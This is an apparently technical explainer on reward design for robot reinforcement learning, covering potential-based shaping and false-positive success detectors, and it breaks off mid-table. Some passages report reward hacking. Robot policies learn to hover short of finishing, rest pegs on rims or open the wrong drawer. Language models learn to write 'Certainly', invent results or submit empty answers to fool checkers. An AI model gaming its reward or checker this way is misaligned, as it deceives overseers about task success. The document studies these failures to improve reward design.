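In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add a progress reward without changing which policy is best. Their method, called potential-based shaping, is the one Robo-Dopamine uses. The engineer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state. In Robo-Dopamine, it is the progress estimate. When the robot moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives an extra reward on top of the ordinary one:

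$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With no discount, going from 30% to 50% complete adds 0.2 to the reward, and slipping back to 30% subtracts 0.2. The subtraction stops a robot from earning reward repeatedly for the same progress. Ng and his co-authors describe an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles near the start because its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away.

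Over an episode of *T* steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs. For example, step 0 adds γΦ(*s*<sub>1</sub>) and step 1 subtracts it. If the engineer sets the potential to 0 when the episode ends, only −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) is left, which the robot can't influence because it depends only on the starting state. The extra reward therefore shifts every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change.

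Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy for some combination of environment and ordinary reward. An engineer who doesn't know exactly how the world responds to the robot's actions can't rule out that the robot is in such an environment.

Failing to set the final potential to 0 can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose success earns 1 and there is no discount. One policy seats the peg in 40% of its attempts and knocks it off the table in the rest, while another always stops at 90% progress. If the final potential is not set to 0, each success earns 1 for completion plus 1 for the gain in progress, so the first policy averages 0.8 and the second 0.9. If it is set to 0, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.

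The guarantee covers only which policy is best, not how fast the robot learns. A misleading potential can slow learning by steering the robot the wrong way for a long time. The most helpful potential is the value function itself, since *r* + *F* is then the advantage. Shaping also does not correct mistakes in the ordinary reward.

### Why hovering can earn more than finishing

Engineers sometimes use an estimate of the robot's current progress as the reward at every step. The robot can then earn more total reward by leaving the task unfinished.

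Suppose the reward at each step is the fraction of the task completed, with no discount, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps but ends early on success. A robot that advances by 5 percentage points per step finishes in 20 steps and earns 0.05 + 0.10 + … + 1, or about 10. Another robot advances at the same speed but stops at 90% and hovers there until time runs out. It earns about 9 on the way and 0.9 in each of the remaining 82 steps, for a total of about 80. A discount factor of 0.96 reduces the totals to about 6 and 16, so hovering still earns more.

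The table shows how three other rewards treat the same two robots.

| Reward | Finishing in 20 steps | Hovering at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Progress level at every step | 10.5 | 82.4 |
| Progress level, minus 1 for every step before success | −8.5 | −17.6 |
| Progress level, plus 100 for finishing | 110.5 | 82.4 |
| Potential-based shaping, plus 1 for finishing | 1 | 0 |

A penalty per step works only if it is large enough. At 0.5 per step, hovering would still earn about 32 and finishing only 1. A penalty of 1 is enough wherever the robot hovers, because progress can't exceed 1 and so waiting never earns anything. Liang and colleagues used this penalty when they trained a physical arm with Robometer to take a bowl out of a dish rack. They added the progress score to a base reward of −1 at every step, or 0 on success, so the total could be positive only at the end of a successful attempt. For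 the task of putting corn in a pot and then adding the lid, they lowered the base reward to −2 until the corn was in, so that moving on to the lid was always worthwhile. As with the log-probability reward for classifiers, crashing then needs a separate penalty.

The completion bonus needed depends on the time limit. In the example it must exceed about 72, but with a limit of 1,000 steps it would have to exceed about 880, because hovering would earn more. Potential-based shaping avoids this calculation. Rewarding only changes in progress, with no reward for completion, does not avoid it, because in the example finishing would earn 1, only slightly more than the 0.9 earned by stopping at 90%. In Robo-Dopamine, robots trained with a similar reward learned to stop before finishing.

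### Yes-or-no and graded scores from a learned model

Lee and colleagues compared types of reward before they built RoboReward, using three simulated tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut over a peg. They gave every reward once, at the end of the attempt, so the comparison does not involve rewards at every step. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, to watch an attempt and predict one of three scores taken from the simulator:

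- success or failure
- progress as any number from 0 to 1
- progress in five levels

They then used each model's predictions to improve a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. The policies learned about equally fast with either kind of progress score, and nearly as fast as with the simulator's true success-or-failure labels. Policies trained with predicted success-or-failure labels did much worse.

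A final yes or no was therefore enough, provided that it was right. The true verdict did not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, yet it worked at least as well as the graded scores. The problem with the learned verdict was probably its errors. When a nut rests on the rim of its peg, a model may have to output either 0 or 1, and the wrong output changes the whole reward. A model with five levels can output 4, and an error of one level does less damage. Lee and colleagues conclude that a progress score is easier to learn, but they did not test why.

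The result covers three tasks with three training runs each, and all the starting policies had learned from demonstrations. It agrees with a later result on the physical WidowX arm, where a person's 0-or-1 scores led to higher success rates than RoboReward's 1-to-5 scores.

### A progress reward compared with a completion reward

Liang and colleagues compared rewards at every step with a reward for completion alone. In simulation, policies learned from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave door. The step-by-step rewards used progress scores from a version of Robometer trained on other tasks in the same family of simulated environments. With these rewards, the policies needed between a quarter and a half as much practice as with the completion reward, averaged over five training runs.

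The team chose these two tasks because a completion reward eventually leads to nearly 100% success on both, so the experiment can measure how quickly the robot learns. A robot can shut a drawer by bumping into it, so training with the completion reward did not involve thousands of failed attempts in a row. On a harder task, a progress reward could have a much larger advantage, but the progress scores would also have to be accurate for a wider range of failures.

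The other comparison used a physical SO-101, an inexpensive arm that did not appear in Robometer's training data. The policy learned offline, from a fixed set of recordings with no new attempts. It had 30 successful and 45 failed recordings of putting bread in a toy oven. For putting a red bowl on a blue plate, it had 20 successful and 15 failed recordings, along with recordings of two other tasks on the same cluttered table. On average, the success rate with Robometer's rewards was 2.4 times that with the best alternative. Policies trained with RoboReward's scores did about as well as those trained with a plain completion reward.

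Offline algorithms don't have to reach a success by chance, because the recordings already contain successes, but they do have to tell which parts of a mixed set of recordings are worth copying. With a completion reward, that information has to propagate back from the last step. A success 50 steps away is worth 0.61 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.005 at 0.9. A high discount factor preserves the signal but makes value estimates noisier, because each one depends on many later steps. Liang and colleagues tried three discount factors with every reward, and Robometer's reward worked best at 0.9, the lowest of the three.

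In this experiment, the reward at every step was the progress level itself, which should encourage hovering. But the policy learned by copying recorded actions, so it had little chance to find a stopping place that wasn't in the recordings.

### Choosing a reward task by task

In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of reward on physical robots. For seven of their eight tasks, including folding a towel, pouring, unscrewing a nut and folding a cardboard box, a person pressed a key to give +1 when the robot succeeded. The robot also received a small penalty for each step and for jerky movements. These penalties encourage speed and smoothness, but they don't measure whether the towel is nearly folded.

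The exception was pushing a T-shaped block into a target position. Lei and colleagues wanted continuous, precise control there, so they gave a reward at every step based on *e*, the error in the block's position and angle:

$$r_{\text{pose}} = e^{-3e} - 1$$

(The first *e* on the right is the mathematical constant.) The reward is 0 when the block is exactly in place and approaches −1 as the error grows. Because it is never positive, the robot can't accumulate reward by hovering near the target. The team also subtracted 1 at every step in which the block barely moved and penalized abrupt changes of action. Such a reward is fairly easy to define for a rigid block, whose position and angle describe it completely, but a towel has no comparable pair of measurements.

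The final policies succeeded in all 1,000 test trials across the eight tasks. Folding a box took more than 800 steps, so a single reward at the end can be enough for a long task. But the robots had demonstrations to learn from, and policies that only imitated them, using 3D images, already succeeded in 48% to 88% of trials. The rate on the block task was 64%, so successes can't have been so rare that the team had to reward progress there. The team did not try both rewards on the same task, so the perfect scores don't show that either was better.

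### Making success common enough to learn from

Demonstrations make sparse reward workable by raising the chance of success. If the policy seats the peg in one attempt in 20 rather than one in 10,000, it should first succeed within a few minutes. HIL-SERL's human corrections have the same effect.

AlphaNIST relies on a store of starting states instead of demonstrations. In these states, parts lie loose on the table, sit in the gripper, hover near their destination or are already partly assembled. A robot that starts with the peg halfway in can finish by chance. Once it does so reliably, it can learn to start with the peg just above the hole, because it only has to reach a position from which it already knows how to finish. In this way, the robot learns to finish from earlier and earlier stages until it can start with a loose peg.

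Software chooses the starting states according to how often the policy has recently succeeded from each one. If that success rate is *p*, the state's weight is

$$w = \varepsilon + \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where ε is a constant that keeps every state in use. Ignoring ε, a state that the policy solves half the time has a weight of 0.5, and one that it solves 1% or 99% of the time has a weight of 0.1. Most practice therefore goes to states where the outcome is uncertain. In the largest runs, with 256,000 simulated robots, this raised the success rate with the binary reward from 84.3% to 97.4%.

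The clearest difference between the rewards appeared when Zhang and colleagues trained one policy on all 20 tasks with 64,000 simulated robots:

| Training | Binary reward | With reaching and alignment rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all tasks | 98.2% | 17.8% |
| A separate policy for each task | 81.4% | 78.3% |

With the binary reward, the shared policy learned even the three small-part tasks that the separate policies had failed to learn, presumably because it could use skills from the other 17. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the progress terms favoured different partial solutions for different parts, while completion meant the same thing for every task.

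The result is stronger evidence against these progress terms than against progress rewards in general. Both terms reward the current level of progress at every step, each with a weight of 0.01. If each can reach 1, a robot that holds its gripper against an aligned part for the full 15 seconds, or 375 steps, earns 7.5 before discounting, compared with 1 for completing the assembly. Hovering can't fully explain the result, since the separate policies did fairly well with the same terms. But the team did not test potential-based shaping or other weights, and with 256,000 robots the shared policy reached 77.4% even with these terms.

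In another experiment, the robot had to assemble ten parts in any order and received a reward only when all ten were in place. It succeeded 84% of the time. In one episode, without any reward for intermediate progress, it moved a distant USB connector closer, inserted a rod, and then returned to the connector.

All of this happened in simulation. The binary reward was never wrong because it came from the true positions of the parts, and the main run used about 65 years' worth of robot time. A workshop provides neither an error-free reward nor that much robot time, but an operator can apply the idea on a small scale, for instance by starting some attempts with the peg already at the mouth of the hole.

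### When each choice is justified

A final yes or no is a good choice when the verdict is reliable and the starting policy sometimes succeeds. The starting success rate can be low, since a person's verdicts were enough to train a WidowX policy that started at 5%. When success is rarer than that, recording a few demonstrations or starting closer to the goal is often less work than designing a progress reward and checking whether the robot can keep collecting it without finishing the task.

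If the robot has to begin with random movements, as SOLE-R1's did, a progress reward may be the only way to get started. A progress reward is also worth using when a policy must learn from a fixed set of good and bad recordings. When the robot learns by trial and error, it is safer to reward changes in progress, with a separate reward for completion, than to reward the level of progress. An engineer who rewards the level anyway should add a penalty per step at least as large as the reward the robot could get by waiting.

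When only a learned model evaluates the robot's attempts and it scores each one once, evidence from simulation favours a graded score over a yes or no. If a person or a well-placed switch can determine success, graded scores have shown no clear advantage.

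## What false positives do to learning

When a detector accepts a failure, the learning algorithm makes the policy more likely to repeat that failure, whereas a missed success only deprives the robot of a useful example and slows learning a little.

Early in training, nearly every attempt fails, so false positives can also outnumber missed successes. Suppose a policy succeeds 5% of the time, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of successes and 95% of failures. In 2,000 attempts, the detector accepts 95 of the 100 successes and 95 of the 1,900 failures, so half of the rewarded episodes are failures. The table shows how this share changes as the policy improves.

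| Policy's success rate | Rewarded successes | Rewarded failures | Share of rewards that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 99 | 84% |
| 5% | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 50% | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 90% | 1,710 | 10 | 0.6% |

If 5% of attempts succeed, a detector that catches every success but has a 5% false positive rate would give 49% of its rewards to failures. Reducing the false positive rate to 1% would lower that share to 16%.

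A detector that checks every frame has many more chances to be wrong. If a failed attempt lasts 100 frames and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.63$$

If the first alarm ends the episode with a reward, 63% of failed attempts are rewarded. The 1,900 failures in the example would then produce about 1,200 false rewards, compared with at most 100 true ones. Bringing the rate back to 5% of failed attempts would require a detector that is wrong on no more than about 1 frame in 2,000.

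### Errors that a policy can repeat

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but a real detector tends to make the same mistake whenever it sees the same kind of scene. Suppose all its false positives are pegs resting on the rim of the hole, which make up 5% of failures. The false positive rate is still 5%, but a policy that rests the peg on the rim now earns a reward every time, rather than one time in 20 as it would if errors were independent. If the policy can rest the peg on the rim in 98% of attempts but seat it in only half, it earns about twice as much reward by resting it on the rim. Once the policy has switched to doing that, the detector is wrong about nearly every failure.

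Singh and colleagues used this reasoning to decide which pictures a person should label while a robot trained. Training pushes the policy towards states that the classifier scores highly, so the errors that matter most are failures with high scores. At regular intervals, a person labelled the highest-scoring state since the last query, for a total of 25 to 75 labels per run on a physical robot. Labelling the states where the classifier was least certain, a common choice in machine learning, worked less well. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) likewise judges a reward model by its false positive rate, because an agent can seek out the states that the model wrongly rates as good.

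### Flipping rewards on purpose

Lin and colleagues compared the effects of false positives and false negatives on a simulated arm that had to move its gripper to a target position. The true reward was positive whenever the gripper was close enough. In one set of runs, the team turned negative rewards into positive ones with a fixed probability. In another, they turned positive rewards into negative ones. The arm still learned the task with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as the rate of false positives rose.

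These errors were random, so the arm could not have learned to trigger them. The likely explanation is that failures outnumber successes. If the gripper is at the target in 50 of 1,000 steps, flipping 20% of the rewards at the target removes only 10 true positives, while flipping 20% of the other rewards adds 190 false positives.

Lin and colleagues therefore designed a reward for goal images that gives no false positives. It is positive only if the current picture matches the goal picture exactly. Two camera images almost never match exactly, so nearly every real success counts as a failure, and the positive rewards come from hindsight relabelling. The team made two changes to limit the damage from the false negatives:

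- **Balancing.** For 45% of the training examples, the software replaces the goal with the picture the robot saw next, which guarantees a positive reward. Another 45% get a later picture from the same episode as their goal, and 10% keep the original goal.
- **Filtering.** The software discards an example with a negative reward if the value function rates it so highly that the robot has probably reached the goal.

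The exact-match reward is given for only one of the acceptable states, so the policy may take longer than necessary, but the delay is limited. Suppose the quickest route to any acceptable state takes *t* steps and moving between two acceptable states takes at most *d*. The best policy under the exact-match reward then needs at most *t* + *d* steps. If *t* is 20 and *d* is 3, the false negatives add at most three steps.

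In simulated reaching and rope pushing, this reward worked nearly as well as one based on the true state. On the rope, policies trained with learned distances between pictures exploited errors in those distances and did not reach reasonable accuracy. The method also worked on a physical Sawyer arm, though only for reaching. Without balancing and filtering, training on the Sawyer eventually broke down, so enough false negatives can do serious harm. The guarantee against false positives also holds only if the picture shows everything relevant. If the gripper hides the hole, an exact match doesn't prove that the peg is in it.

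### When a reward is worse than none

The later paper *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar asymmetry with vision-language rewards, in games rather than on robots. The agents played *Montezuma's Revenge*, a two-dimensional survival game and a grid-world navigation task. They received each game's own sparse reward plus a reward for how closely their behaviour matched a written instruction, measured by the similarity of the two encodings. These agents did worse on average than agents given the sparse reward alone. Their average scores were 41% to 49% below those of agents that also received a bonus for exploring new states, compared with 28% below for agents given only the sparse reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the instruction was to get a key and leave the room, but the agent earned vision-language rewards even for falling off cliffs.

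Huang and colleagues separated the effects of the two errors by building two artificial versions of the reward from the game's true state. One left out the reward at a share of the correct places. The other rewarded every correct place but also gave a reward of 0.1 at wrong places covering the same share of the map. The false positives did more damage, although each was small and the agent could collect it only once. The researchers acknowledge that their games have very sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the effect, and that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help an agent explore.

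### When noise leaves the best policy unchanged

The theory is more optimistic about random errors. Let ρ<sup>+</sup> be the chance that a detector accepts a failure and ρ<sup>−</sup> the chance that it rejects a success. If these chances are the same for every failure and every success, the average reward for an attempt with true result *r*\* (1 or 0) is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

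The detector in the first example has a *J* of 0.9, so a policy with a true success rate of *p* receives an average reward of 0.05 + 0.9*p*. A better policy still receives more, even when half of its rewards are false. As long as *J* is above zero, meaning the detector accepts successes more often than failures, this noise doesn't change which policy is best.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for a common method of training language models, which compares several answers to the same question. If *q* is the share of wrong answers, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the learning rate, then

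$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,q^2(1-q)^2$$

If *J* is positive, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear, and if it is negative, they become more common until they dominate. If *J* is zero, the model does not learn systematically. When *J* is positive, the noise mainly affects how fast the model learns, not the final result. An experiment that trained a model on programming problems with artificially flipped rewards confirmed the boundary at zero.

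An engineer who knows the error rates can also correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) replaces each observed 1 with (1 − ρ<sup>+</sup>)/*J* and each observed 0 with −ρ<sup>+</sup>/*J*. For the example detector these are 1.06 and −0.06, which average exactly 1 over true successes and 0 over failures. The corrected rewards vary more, and the upper bound on the number of samples needed grows as 1/*J*². The bound is 1.2 times as high as with perfect rewards when *J* is 0.9, but 100 times as high when *J* is 0.1. A robot that can make only a few hundred attempts may therefore use them all before it learns the task, even though in theory it would eventually succeed.

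The guarantee for yes-or-no rewards does not hold for graded ones. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) points out that random errors among several reward levels can change which policy is best. Suppose a model that scores attempts from 1 to 5 gives a 5 to every attempt that deserves a 4, but gives a 3 to a fifth of the attempts that deserve a 5. The attempts that deserve a 4 then average 5, while those that deserve a 5 average 4.6.

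The more serious limitation is the assumption that every failure is equally likely to fool the detector. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, dropped that assumption in experiments with language models learning to add decimals. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models stopped using the format and ended up about as accurate as usual. Systematic false positives had much worse effects:

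- When the checker accepted answers that were close enough, it was soon accepting almost every wrong answer. The models stopped improving because nearly everything they wrote earned a reward.
- When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to start with that word. They still did the arithmetic, but their accuracy levelled off below normal.
- When the trigger was "python", the models wrote code-like text with a made-up result, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

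The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when false positives were very rare at the start.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of language-model training and similarly concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors can still do harm. With rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, one model reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without noise, but another collapsed at 30%. Chance also affects whether a policy finds an exploit. Five of ten training runs against one model judge collapsed, mostly into submitting empty answers. These results come from text, but exploitation requires only a detector with repeatable errors and a policy that can reach them.

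### Six true rewards and 45 false ones

The clearest recent figures from a physical robot come from Liang and colleagues, who logged the rewards while an arm learned to take a bowl out of a dish rack. RoboReward 4B produced 6 true positives and 45 false positives, while Robometer produced 18 true positives and no false ones. Many of RoboReward's false positives occurred when the arm moved the wrong object.

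Seven in eight of RoboReward's success reports were therefore false, yet the success rate of the policy trained on them rose from 20% to 55%. That fits the theory if RoboReward accepted real successes more often than failures, but the log doesn't include missed successes, so it isn't enough to confirm this. RoboReward also scored attempts while they were in progress, not only at the end, which gave it many more chances to be wrong.

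Robometer accepted no failed attempts, which is encouraging, but the result comes from one short run. The run lasted 10,000 steps with a limit of 240 per attempt, so it could have included at most 41 full-length failures. Accepting none of 41 is compatible with a true false positive rate of about 7%, or more if there were fewer failures. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that training on Robometer in simulation increased both successes and wrong-object failures.

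### Four ways to earn a false reward

There is still little evidence from physical robots. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, reports that research on how far a robot policy can exploit a learned success detector is largely undeveloped. Most claims that a reward model resists exploitation come from the model's developers. The known cases and hazards fall into four types.

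RoboReward's false rewards at the dish rack are the clearest case of rewarding a robot for handling the wrong object. The movement looked right, and a reward model that mostly recognises picking and placing can miss this kind of error.

RoboReward gave top scores to near misses in which the arm dropped corn beside the pot. The starting policy already tended to drop it there, and after training the arm still often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack. The false rewards therefore seem to have preserved an existing mistake rather than created a new one.

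In the best-known example of a blocked view causing a false positive, a simulated claw only appeared to be grasping an object. Physical grippers often hide the end of an insertion, so the same error can occur even when the policy hasn't learned to block the view.

An object can be in the right place for a moment and then fall, as a toy octopus did in Google's grasping experiment. A detector that checked only at the moment of lifting would have counted that attempt as a success. The experiment's drop test gave the robot no reward for it, so this is a documented hazard rather than an exploit.

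The danger is probably greatest for a policy that starts with random movements, as SOLE-R1's did.

### Cheap defences and their cost in missed successes

The easiest way to reduce false positives is to raise the threshold for success. *VLAW* (2026), which trains a robot policy together with a learned simulator, found that its reward model accepted too many failures when it answered yes or no. Counting an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives on 40 human-labelled attempts.

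A higher detection threshold reduces false positives but misses more successes. Suppose it makes the example detector accept 1% of failures instead of 5%, but only 70% of successes instead of 95%. In 2,000 attempts with 100 successes, the detector would give 70 true rewards and 19 false ones. The robot would need about 29 attempts for each true reward instead of 21, but about a fifth of the rewards would be false instead of half.

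Huang and colleagues choose the threshold by deciding what share of successes they are willing to miss. To keep at least 90%, for example, the engineer scores a set of known successes and sets the threshold just below the scores of the top 90%. Their agents receive the reward only once, so they can't collect it repeatedly by staying in the same state. With one of their two reward models, this raised the grid-world score by 151% but slightly lowered the score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards were already scarce. The threshold limits missed successes but not the number of failures that score above it.

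**Requiring several consecutive positive frames** before declaring success removes almost all false alarms if errors are independent across frames. If each frame has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 100 frames is 63%, but the chance of three in a row is about 0.01%. However, neighbouring frames look nearly the same, so errors tend to persist. If a false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, 81% last at least three frames, and the rule removes only about a fifth. The rule is most useful against transient states, such as a peg that bounces out of the hole. At ten frames a second, requiring three frames adds only 0.2 seconds of delay, but it can miss a success if the part stays visible only briefly or the detector's score flickers around the threshold.

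A second camera helps when the first has a blocked or misleading view. If each camera has the example detector's accuracy and their errors are independent, requiring both to detect success reduces the false positive rate from 5% to 0.25%. It also raises the share of missed successes from 5% to about 10%, and to far more if the gripper often blocks one camera. The errors are unlikely to be independent when the robot has the wrong object, because both cameras see the same wrong object.

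**Judging only at the end** gives the detector one chance to make a mistake instead of 100. In the frame example, 1% of failed attempts would earn a reward instead of 63%. The check can also happen after the gripper has opened and moved out of the way. But if the robot seats the peg at step 30 and knocks it out at step 80, it gets no reward for having seated it. The robot also can't stop when it finishes, so an attempt that needed 30 steps takes the full 100, and a successful policy gets less than a third as many attempts per hour.

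These defences can be combined, but a repeatable mistake may get past all four. If a detector can't distinguish a red cup from an orange one, it may accept the wrong cup with high confidence, for many frames, from both cameras and at the end of the episode. An engineer then has to correct the detector by rewording its instruction or retraining it on labelled examples of that failure.

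## Whether a reward model can be vetted before a policy trains on it

Training a policy on a physical robot takes hours or days, but a reward model can score a few hundred recordings in minutes. If those scores showed which reward models would train bad policies, an engineer could reject those models before training began. Developers already publish such tests, and some treat a good result as evidence that a model will work in training.

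### What the offline measures miss

An offline measure compares a reward model's scores with the correct labels on a fixed set of recordings. Mean absolute error, the average gap between the two, doesn't show which attempts the model gets wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 recordings are failures labeled 1 and 10 are successes labeled 5. Model A gives 40 of the failures a 2, model B gives 10 of the failures a 5, and both score all other recordings correctly. Both have an error of 0.4, but half of model B's top scores go to failures.

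Value-order correlation measures whether scores rise over the course of a successful attempt, so it doesn't test how a reward model scores failures. TOPReward did very well on this measure in its developers' tests. But in a physical-robot experiment in *D&A* (2026), it gave high rewards to successes and failures alike, and the policy trained on it succeeded only 5% of the time. *D&A* introduces a rival reward model, which gave no reward when the robot handled a toy ice-cream cone instead of a banana. The policy trained on that model succeeded 100% of the time.

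Kendall's τ, the rank correlation between attempts, does include failed attempts. In one of Liang and colleagues' simulated experiments, training a reward model to compare pairs of videos raised τ from 0.63 to 0.74 but lowered value-order correlation from 0.96 to 0.90. Adding failed attempts to the training data raised τ to 0.92, and policies learned faster with this reward model than with either earlier version.

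But τ measures only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that a good ranking is not evidence of calibrated progress, meaning that a score of 0.7 need not mean the task is 70% done. Small gaps can also slow learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this in language models. They proved that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

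$$\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$$

where Var(*r*) is the variance of the scores that the starting policy's outputs receive. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound tenfold, even if the model ranks every output correctly.

The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a reward model gives 0 if the robot misses a cup and between 0.97 and 1 if it grasps the cup, depending on where the cup ends up. The scores vary widely for a policy that often misses, but hardly at all for one that always grasps the cup and often puts it in the wrong place. Razin and colleagues conclude that no test of a reward model alone can show how well a particular policy will learn from it.

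The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. AUROC averages over all failures, so if most of them are easy to recognise, it can be high even when the model mistakes a rare kind of failure for success.

### Does offline accuracy predict the trained policy?

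Lee and colleagues give the most optimistic evidence. They measured the error of an untrained reward model and several versions from different stages of its training on held-out recordings of three simulated tasks, then trained policies with each version. Accuracy and policy success had a correlation of 0.83, so a straight line would account for about 69% of the variation in success. They conclude that held-out accuracy is an effective guide to how well a reward model will train policies.

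The reward model with the lower benchmark error also trained better policies on the physical WidowX arm, where RoboReward 8B outperformed Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on both tasks. However, this comparison included only two models, so a random guess would have a 50% chance of picking the better one.

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulation. It tested two reward models on about 10,000 attempts from each of four groups of tasks. Both did poorly on the same group, and reinforcement learning improved the policies least there.

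Other results suggest that a reward model's offline score can be a poor guide to the policy it will train. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that reward models with clearly different offline scores led to policies of similar quality on 12 simulated control tasks. In experiments with language models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on a standard benchmark correlated negatively with the improvement in the trained models. Accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set was a much better guide.

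These findings are compatible with the correlation that Lee and colleagues found. Their simulated reward models were versions of one model, tested on the same tasks that the policies then learned, so they probably differed more in overall quality than in the kinds of mistakes they made. An engineer choosing between unrelated models for a new task cannot assume the same about those models.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low error in a reward model does not guarantee low regret, which is the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the trained one. For instance, a model that errs only on pegs resting on the rim can have a tiny error rate on recordings where such pegs are rare.

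### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack*, released in October 2026, cites this warning and documents a case in which the usual tests missed such a problem. The team simulated a cabinet with its upper drawer already partly open and instructed a robot arm to "open the middle drawer". An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

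The starting policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then gave it 5,040 practice attempts. The reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on eight frames of each attempt. In control runs, the reward was the distance the middle drawer actually opened, up to 54 mm. The outcome counts came from the simulator, so they do not depend on a reward model.

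| Reward | Training runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its developers' training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point change under the true reward is too small to distinguish from zero. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in all five Robometer runs, and three repeat runs gave similar results. Only the reward differed between the Robometer and control runs, so it must have caused the increase.

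The Robometer developers' recipe, which combines progress scores with a penalty per step, didn't help. In related experiments on the same task, its rule for ending an attempt as a success accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. Robometer had given no false rewards when used to train an arm to empty a dish rack, so a reward model that gives no false rewards on one task may still give them on another.

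To find the cause, the team scored the same videos under different instructions. The scores fell almost to zero when the instruction was "pick up the cup". When it was "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer's scores reflected whether the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction named.

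### Why both usual checks passed

Before training a policy, an engineer would normally check that the reward model separates successes from failures. During training, they would check that the success rate rises. Robometer passed both checks.

Its AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850. But of the 424 failures, only 72 involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure. If λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer, and each subscript names the failures that the successes are compared with, then

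$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong drawer}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}$$

Wrong-drawer failures were 72 of the 424 failures, so λ is 0.17. Robometer's AUROC was 0.539, barely better than chance, for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures, and 0.914 for separating them from other failures. The overall AUROC is the weighted average, 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914, or 0.850. Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall AUROC would have been about 0.76.

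The success rate rose because training mostly replaced attempts that had achieved little. The team also trained a different starting policy on another drawer layout and compared its test attempts before and after training, across five runs. Among attempts that had failed for reasons other than the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, so the higher success rate hid the new wrong-drawer failures.

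### How training reweights outcomes

A simple rule predicts this result. Many training methods let a policy pursue reward but penalise it for moving away from its starting behaviour. Suppose outcome *i* has probability *q<sub>i</sub>* before training and *p<sub>i</sub>* after, with a score of *r<sub>i</sub>*. The method maximises

$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \beta\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the size of the penalty. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one outcome to another must gain nothing, so the derivative with respect to every *p<sub>i</sub>* must equal the same constant *c*:

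$$r_i - \beta\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} - \beta = c$$

Solving for *p<sub>i</sub>* gives

$$p_i \propto q_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}$$

The table applies this rule with β = 0.5 to starting rates close to those of the drawer policy. The scores are invented.

| Outcome | Before | Score | e<sup>score/0.5</sup> | Before × e<sup>score/0.5</sup> | After |
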